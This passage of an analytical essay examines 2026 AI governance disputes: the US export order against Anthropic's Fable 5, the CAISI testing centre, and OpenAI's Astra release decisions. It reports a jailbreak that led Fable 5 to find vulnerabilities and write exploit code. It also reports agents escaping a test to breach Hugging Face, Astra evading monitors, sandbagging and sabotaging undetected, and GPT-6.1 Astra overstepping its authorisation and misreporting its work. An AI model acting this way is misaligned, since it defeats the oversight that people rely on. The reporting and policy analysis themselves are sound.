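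At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times (2026), he required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The requirement therefore covered foreign residents and, as Fortune (2026) noted, Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

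The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States. Even a nationality check that caught 99.9% of foreign users would have let 50,000 through if a model had 50 million of them, and each could have been a violation.

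On 26 June the department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Until 12 June, Fable 5 would have stayed available while the two sides argued about it. Lutnick's letter reversed that default, so the model stayed unavailable until the department was satisfied, and Anthropic lost business each day the argument continued.

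The department's legal authority was also open to question. Lutnick relied on a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had never used before, according to an expert cited by Dawn. Other experts pointed out that people use AI models remotely and that the export regulations do not control remote access. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress called the order a significant new application of export controls.

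### What the two sides disputed

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, published by CNN, identified Amazon, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed it. The researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

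| Question | Government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Did a bypass exist? | yes | yes |
| How much capability did it release? | as much as Mythos | nothing that weaker models lacked |
| What is the right comparison? | not stated publicly | other models already on the market |

Officials have explained little of their side. Gold reports the claim about Mythos-level capabilities but not the evidence for it. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but this does not show what the bypass would let them do. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

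Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. By 30 June it had tested this more widely and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

These results show that the Amazon demonstration gave an attacker little new. They are weaker evidence of what the bypass could do on harder tasks. Suppose testers give a weak model and a bypassed Fable 5 the same ten easy flaws, and each finds all ten. On ten hard flaws, the weak model might find one, while the bypassed Fable 5 might find one or nine, and the easy test would not show which. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its post gives no results on harder flaws.

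The choice of comparison depends on the question. Anthropic was right to judge the harm in the demonstration itself by what attackers could already do with other models. Someone worried about the safeguards would ask what else the same bypass might get a model as capable as Mythos to do. Both questions are reasonable, and officials and the company could reach different conclusions without disputing anything in Amazon's report.

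Anthropic's first account, on 12 June, also did not mention the exploit code that the company disclosed on 30 June. It described a demonstration that identified a few minor vulnerabilities. If every model Anthropic tested could write that code, the omission makes little difference to the danger, but it shows why officials might not have wanted to rely on the developer's description alone.

### How much a narrow bypass matters

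Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. With a smaller margin, the classifiers might stop 95 of the dangerous requests and wrongly block 1% of the others, about 10,000. With a larger margin, they might stop 99 and wrongly block 3%, about 30,000. The larger margin would therefore stop four more dangerous requests and block about 20,000 more harmless ones.

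A bypass can therefore succeed without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic put the Amazon finding in this minor category and described the behaviour as routine defensive work. The classification is less clear-cut than it sounds, because in the same post Anthropic gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, one that could serve either attack or defence. The company accepts that some minor jailbreaks extend to such requests. Someone more worried about attackers could call the same behaviour harmful.

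A universal jailbreak would be much more serious, because it would allow many kinds of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said that government, British and private testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It expected someone to find one eventually, because it doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant.

Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, as a general standard, halt nearly all releases by the leading developers. That is correct if the standard allows no bypasses at all. A government could instead defend a standard that requires stronger safeguards for models that can do more harm. It might then recall Fable 5 over a flaw that it would tolerate in a weaker model. The department did not publicly commit to either standard, so nobody could say which one Anthropic had failed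 to meet.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Their view carries some weight because assessing vulnerabilities is their job, although defenders who want access to a powerful tool are not neutral about a ban on it.

Politics makes the government's motives hard to judge, as it did with Russia's toothfish veto. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials gave a different reason for acting, which was that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. The government issued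 the order late on a Friday with little evidence attached, which is consistent with either a political motive or the officials' explanation.

### The federal testing centre

The government could consult its own experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department, the department that issued the order. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 but left its main work much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Developers submit models voluntarily. By May 2026 CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*.

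The centre seems to have tested the disputed model days before it went offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre's director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but that the evaluations apparently had little influence on the outcome. In Transformer's account, the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

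Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave Congress a different impression in July when he testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, but he denied that the order was based on a phone call.

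Both accounts could be true if CAISI assessed the model and other officials then decided on other grounds. CAISI's own findings would help show whether that happened, but the only public description of its view comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in reporting a favourable one. Anthropic said on 30 June that the centre's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought so before 12 June, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. But they may instead have reached that view during the negotiations.

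CAISI was not allowed to publish its side. Within about a week of the executive order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop releasing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing. Secrecy can be sensible when a report would teach attackers something, but CAISI could have published a conclusion about severity without describing the technique.

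Neither the government nor the developers have to follow CAISI's advice, whereas the Gulf Council's scientists can bind the council with theirs. According to Transformer, CAISI has about $15 million in funding for 2026, while the British institute has almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. In their reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the developers credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

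Its leadership also kept changing. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent agency, then took over as acting director.

Kessler explained that a letter telling one company that it needs a licence does not go through the review used for licence applications, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments take part. The procedure is fast, which would matter in a real emergency, but it also meant that no other department had to check whether the evidence was strong enough.

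### What ended the deadlock

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June and spoke to them almost daily. In his letter of 26 June, which Axios saw, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He allowed Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list or the licence requirements. This first step restored the more dangerous version to users the government trusted, while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained unavailable.

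The second letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. These commitments concern future conduct and do not settle how dangerous the Amazon bypass had been.

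The negotiations produced new safeguards and tests. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. A persistent attacker could still get through. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. Real attempts are not independent, however, and monitoring staff can more easily spot a user who fails dozens of times. Anthropic also expects any answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs.

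The change caused more false alarms for users during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic and the officials could both accept it without conceding their positions on whether the bypass had been dangerous. The classifier seems to have been the kind of option that Sarewitz and Pielke described, one that both sides preferred to further conflict. The department's power also mattered, because only the department could end the shutdown.

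When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. "Now" implies that something had improved, but he did not explain what. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Stanciuc's (2026) *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents Anthropic's promises as the condition for the withdrawal. The technical question remains open because the public has Anthropic's comparison with weaker models but no government analysis to check it against.

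Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the next dispute, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

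A scale like this would have made the June argument more precise. Anthropic would presumably have scored the Amazon bypass low on the first criterion, and a government that believed the bypass released Mythos-level capability would have scored it high. They would still have needed a test on harder tasks to decide which score was right. The first criterion also uses Anthropic's preferred comparison with other models, which gets more lenient as those models improve, since a jailbreak that would be alarming today may add little to existing tools next year.

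By September, Anthropic was releasing new versions again. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company made Fable 5.1 generally available with adjusted safeguards but kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners.

### The restriction on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the government approved it.

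| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | licence requirement with penalties | request |
| Timing | three days after release | before public release |
| Reported concern | a bypass, and foreign military use | advanced capabilities |
| Access meanwhile | no customers at first, then an approved list for Mythos 5 | approved partners |
| Public access | Fable 5 from 1 July | from 9 July |

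The delay probably did less damage than Anthropic's shutdown because OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product people were already using. But the request came with no reported bypass that OpenAI could rebut or fix. A developer can block a specific technique within two weeks, but the objection that its model is too capable is harder to answer. Better measurements might not have helped much, because METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

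OpenAI objected to this kind of government access process becoming "the long-term default". Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Neither company got what it wanted, because officials controlled both releases and no statute specified what evidence the officials needed. Transformer reports that CAISI was also only peripherally involved in the GPT-5.6 decision.

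### The unpublished framework

The June executive order had called for a formal testing process by 1 August. In early August, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

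tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, relaying Axios, describes what the framework should cover. It is meant to set a procedure for deciding which models fall under it, and standards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. The government can have up to 30 days with a covered model before its release. The White House is keeping the criteria for covered models secret, along with the method for assessing their cyber capabilities, except from developers and researchers who need them.

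Withholding test questions makes sense because a developer who had them could train a model to pass the test. The case for withholding the threshold is weaker. A fisherman who knows how a catch limit is calculated can't use that knowledge to increase the number of fish, and outsiders who know the rule can check whether officials followed it. If the Commerce Department had published a standard for jailbreaks before June, outsiders could have compared the Amazon finding with it.

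OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still confidential on 10 September, and the White House had not indicated when that might change. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place.

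The process is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers did not follow the June order. A company that declines the request, which is unenforceable, could therefore face a licence requirement at short notice. In October the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomed a separate voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers, but found no clear account of when the government may intervene in a release, or on what grounds.

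CAISI has a role in the framework under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official said they were moving because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions.

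On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials. The centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress had begun asking about in August. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

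Being closer to the White House might give the testers some of the influence they lacked in June. It would also make their findings less useful in the next dispute between the government and a developer, because the testers would work for one of the parties. The southern bluefin tuna commission brought in outside scientists to limit a similar problem.

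## OpenAI's Astra models and the decisions to hold releases back

The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, but OpenAI decided for itself when to release its Astra models. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest cybersecurity risk category. Less than four weeks later it withheld a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not keep closely enough to what users had authorised.

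### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has two thresholds.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
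| General meaning | significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent |
| In cybersecurity | for example, automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| When safeguards must be sufficient | before release | during development as well |

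Staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper tests, such as trials by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, on the safeguards. The group can then recommend releasing the model, limiting the release, or strengthening the safeguards, or it can ask for more evidence.

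The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation. Company leaders can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. Only the board of directors can reverse a decision to overrule the group. The group therefore can neither cause a stalemate nor stop a release, whereas the Gulf Council's scientists can cap the red snapper catch.

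Outsiders might never learn that the group had objected. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with some redactions, but it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation.

OpenAI also allowed itself an exception for competition. If it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition requires little if the other developer has hardly any safeguards.

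### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI reached this view after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

OpenAI acted on the doubt before it had a firm finding, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised to let government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

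OpenAI had also had a serious accident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some work on Astra, while it isolated its training systems more securely. It delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

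On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. A perfect score means that the test is too easy to measure the model's limits. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. A model that could write 70% of the exploits unaided and had memorised the rest would also score 100%.

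OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Researchers had disclosed all 20 between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It also found and exploited two vulnerabilities that were not on the list and that V8's maintainers did not yet know about, which memorisation does not explain well.

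Experts then tested Astra on well-protected software. It broke out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, and took full control of an operating system starting from an ordinary user account. These results are more relevant to the threshold than either benchmark because they involve unknown flaws in hardened systems. Whether Astra met the threshold is open to doubt, since the threshold requires "many" such systems and OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system. It was reasonable to resolve that doubt towards Critical because unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than inadequate ones.

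### Whether the safeguards were enough

Despite Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI separately judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it released the model two days later.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its confidence in the safeguards on the same day, so there was no publicly known period when the halt applied. In 2025 it also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. The September announcement uses the 2025 definition of Critical and does not mention a new version of the framework.

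OpenAI had to guard against attackers using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody asked for. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provide a second layer of protection, and if they independently stopped 95% of the requests Astra failed to refuse, about 0.4% of all the requests would get through. The true figure could be higher, because a jailbreak that works on Astra may also work on the classifiers. OpenAI initially restricted the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers.

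To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Astra's true rate may still be above zero, since a model that makes no attempts in 100 tests, for example, could have a true rate as high as about 3%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour also raised about half as many serious flags as its predecessor's.

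Evidence that a more capable model misbehaves less often than an earlier one is not enough to show that it is safe. If Astra misbehaves half as often but can do three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by half.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI monitors, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI pointed out that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That is a fair reply to the concern that Astra is already hiding something, but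 OpenAI still relies partly on monitors that the model can sometimes evade. Astra's good scores are also less convincing because it can underperform unnoticed.

Internal and outside *red-teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested Astra's safeguards. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence, the chief executive or a designee decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI decides whether third parties test a model or its safeguards, and the advisory group decides whether to ask independent experts for an opinion. Outsiders could therefore find flaws in Astra's safeguards, but only OpenAI, which stood to earn money from the release, could judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

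### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not yet release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. The model was better than earlier ones at avoiding "laziness", meaning it kept working when it ran into difficulty, but Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope.

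The two can conflict whenever an agent meets an obstacle. If a system refuses it access to a file, a lazy agent stops, while a persistent one looks for another way in, which it may not be authorised to use. If each attempt has a 2% chance of exceeding the agent's authorisation, an agent that makes ten attempts has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once. A user could catch some of these mistakes from an accurate account of the work, so poor reporting makes the problem worse.

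A company can combine mixed results like these in different ways. Suppose it scores two models out of 100.

| | Persistence | Staying within authorisation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Newer model | 90 | 80 | 85 |

If the company goes by the average score, it releases the newer model. If every model must score at least 85 for staying within its authorisation, the newer one fails, however persistent it is. Jain's mention of a bar suggests such a minimum, but Beaumont writes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like weighing one result against the other. Jain's published remarks include no scores and do not specify the bar, so outsiders cannot tell which method OpenAI used. They also don't make clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within scope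 than GPT-6 Astra, or just not good enough given its greater persistence.

The decision came after an incident on 20 September, when another OpenAI model exploited a network flaw during training and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Executives of the leading AI companies were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra. Political pressure may have made OpenAI more cautious, although Jain gave a specific reason that reflects poorly on the product.

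### The dispute over unreleased models

In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether some unreleased models should ever be released. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Researchers were still looking for ways to contain and control the models. Some staff wanted to keep them for internal use only, and others thought their companies should stop development immediately. Several feared that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were and would choose profit over safety.

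The report is good evidence that the disagreement exists at both companies, but not of how common it is. Alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones, and readers cannot check what the sources know or which models they mean. Separately, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet.

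One unnamed researcher argued that if companies keep making models smarter, the models will eventually be able to trick the people testing them. A dangerous model might then pass its tests as often as a safe one, and decision-makers would learn nothing from a pass. In the invented example with a 17.5% probability of danger, the model would then stay unreleased however many tests it passed. The worry has some basis, since Astra could underperform unnoticed when told to. Better tests may still be possible, and developers can also reduce the harm a model could do by limiting who can use it and what it can access.

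Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe, but he called the fears a distraction. He therefore seems to disagree with the most worried researchers more about how likely the danger is, or how much proof to require, than about what to do if it is real.

### Why keeping a model internal does not make it safe

An unreleased OpenAI model carried out the Hugging Face breach. The model that reached the internet in September was still in training. Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but does not stop the model from acting without authorisation inside the company or someone from stealing it.

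Internal use can give a model more access than customers would. OpenAI's employees may connect it to company code, infrastructure and Slack, where staff discuss their work. The model may also help build its successor, and internal tests may lack the safeguards used on public products. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

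The earlier arithmetic assumed that withholding a dangerous system causes no loss. Suppose instead that staff keep using it, and that if it is dangerous this causes a loss of 20. Stopping internal use as well would avoid that loss, but would raise the cost of withholding a safe system from 10 to 12. At a 17.5% probability of danger, the expected losses are:

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| release the model | 17.5 |
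| withhold it but keep using it internally | 11.75 |
| withhold it and stop internal use | 9.9 |

Withholding the model is still better than releasing it, but stopping internal use as well is better than either. A large enough internal risk could be an argument for releasing the model only if the company refuses to consider stopping internal use.

### OpenAI's new requirements

On the day it announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally become *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers make in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each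 new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the change and names GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company has held back. Frontier models have no live access to the internet during training. OpenAI tests its containment system by having its strongest models try to escape, and it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It monitors every internal use in which a model operates tools.

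Under the reviews, a model now stays at its current stage by default until someone approves the next one, so doubt about the evidence keeps it there. The reviews also apply before employees start using a model, which is when they are needed if the argument about internal risk is right. But OpenAI still decides whether its own models advance, and it says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves it free to skip that step. It began admitting outside assessors in November, though Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers consider their access too narrow.

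### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes between postponing the next model's training and pausing releases. Amodei also described a third decision, to limit internal use.

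| What Anthropic held back | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|
| general release of new frontier models | classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough |
| full internal use of one frontier model | staff were still testing it and strengthening monitoring |
| initial training of the next model, from November to January | time to improve security, alignment and staffing |

The six-week delay applied to Anthropic's next model, which the company had not yet begun to train, so there were no test results to dispute. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, which Anthropic itself would judge.

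Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 more employees to safety work and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which Amodei considered typical of what AI is now finding across the industry. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones, so that staff have time to notice problems before the model can affect later ones.

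Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of progress would have taken about twelve weeks the year before. The final model may be less than six weeks late, because Anthropic could make up some of the time in later stages of training. Investors did not seem worried. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

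### A threshold for every company

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development but not stopping it. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants a law that would let regulators block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, including models used only inside a company. He prefers this to limiting computing power because such a law would reward companies for making their technology safer. He suggests that the federal testing centre, CAISSI, could determine when a pause is needed.

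Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a similar proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each capability threshold. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI says it paused its own training without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common rules would remove some of that disadvantage, but the proposal does not settle who would enforce them.

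OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of one in 20 every time, its perplexity is 20. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies, partly because models divide text into different pieces. If one model splits a passage into 1,000 pieces and has a perplexity of 20, another that splits it into 1,500 pieces and predicts the whole passage equally well has a perplexity of 20^(1,000/1,500), or about 7.4. The companies could correct for this by agreeing on a common unit of text. A harder problem is that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous while its score stayed the same. OpenAI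 proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations. It has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

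## Outside expert panels on AI and what discussion can settle

OpenAI and Anthropic largely judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. Outside experts could provide a second opinion, as the tuna commission's advisory panel did. Governments and developers have tried three ways of involving such experts in AI oversight. The three differ in who picks the experts and what the experts may see, but none requires anyone to act on the advice.

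### The International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 to support an international review of the science of AI safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Its second full edition appeared in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including the European Union and the United Nations, nominated members of the report's advisory panel, but the writers have the final say over its content.

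The writers must summarise the evidence without recommending policy, so governments still have to decide which error is worse. The writers rely mainly on published work and cannot make a company hand over its test results.

The International AI Safety Report does not require its contributors to agree before publication. Bengio wrote in the first edition that they still disagreed on several questions, large and small. Where researchers differ, the report describes the competing positions. On loss of control over AI, for example, some experts find the scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention. This approach avoids the stalemates that a consensus rule can cause, but it gives a government little help in choosing between the positions.

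The report calls the government's problem an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early, on weak evidence, may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for proof, the harm from AI may come first. According to the 2026 edition, several developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 while they were still unsure of the danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

The dilemma is much milder for some measures than for others. Anthropic could apply its extra safeguards on weak evidence because they were a fairly small burden and could be removed later. Withdrawing a widely used model is much more disruptive, so officials have better reason to ask for stronger evidence first. Waiting also helps less when the technology changes quickly. If a study takes nine months and developers release a better model every three, the results describe a model three releases old. Bengio's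 team published two shorter updates in late 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives its experts a more direct way to influence decisions. Under Article 68, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 members to advise its AI Office on general-purpose models. Members must be independent of AI developers, take instructions from no one, and publicly declare their interests.

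If the panel needs information that only a developer has, it can ask the Commission to request it. The Commission may do so if the panel's request is well founded and the information is necessary for the panel's work. The panel therefore has no direct right to a developer's data, but it is more likely to see some than the international report's writers are.

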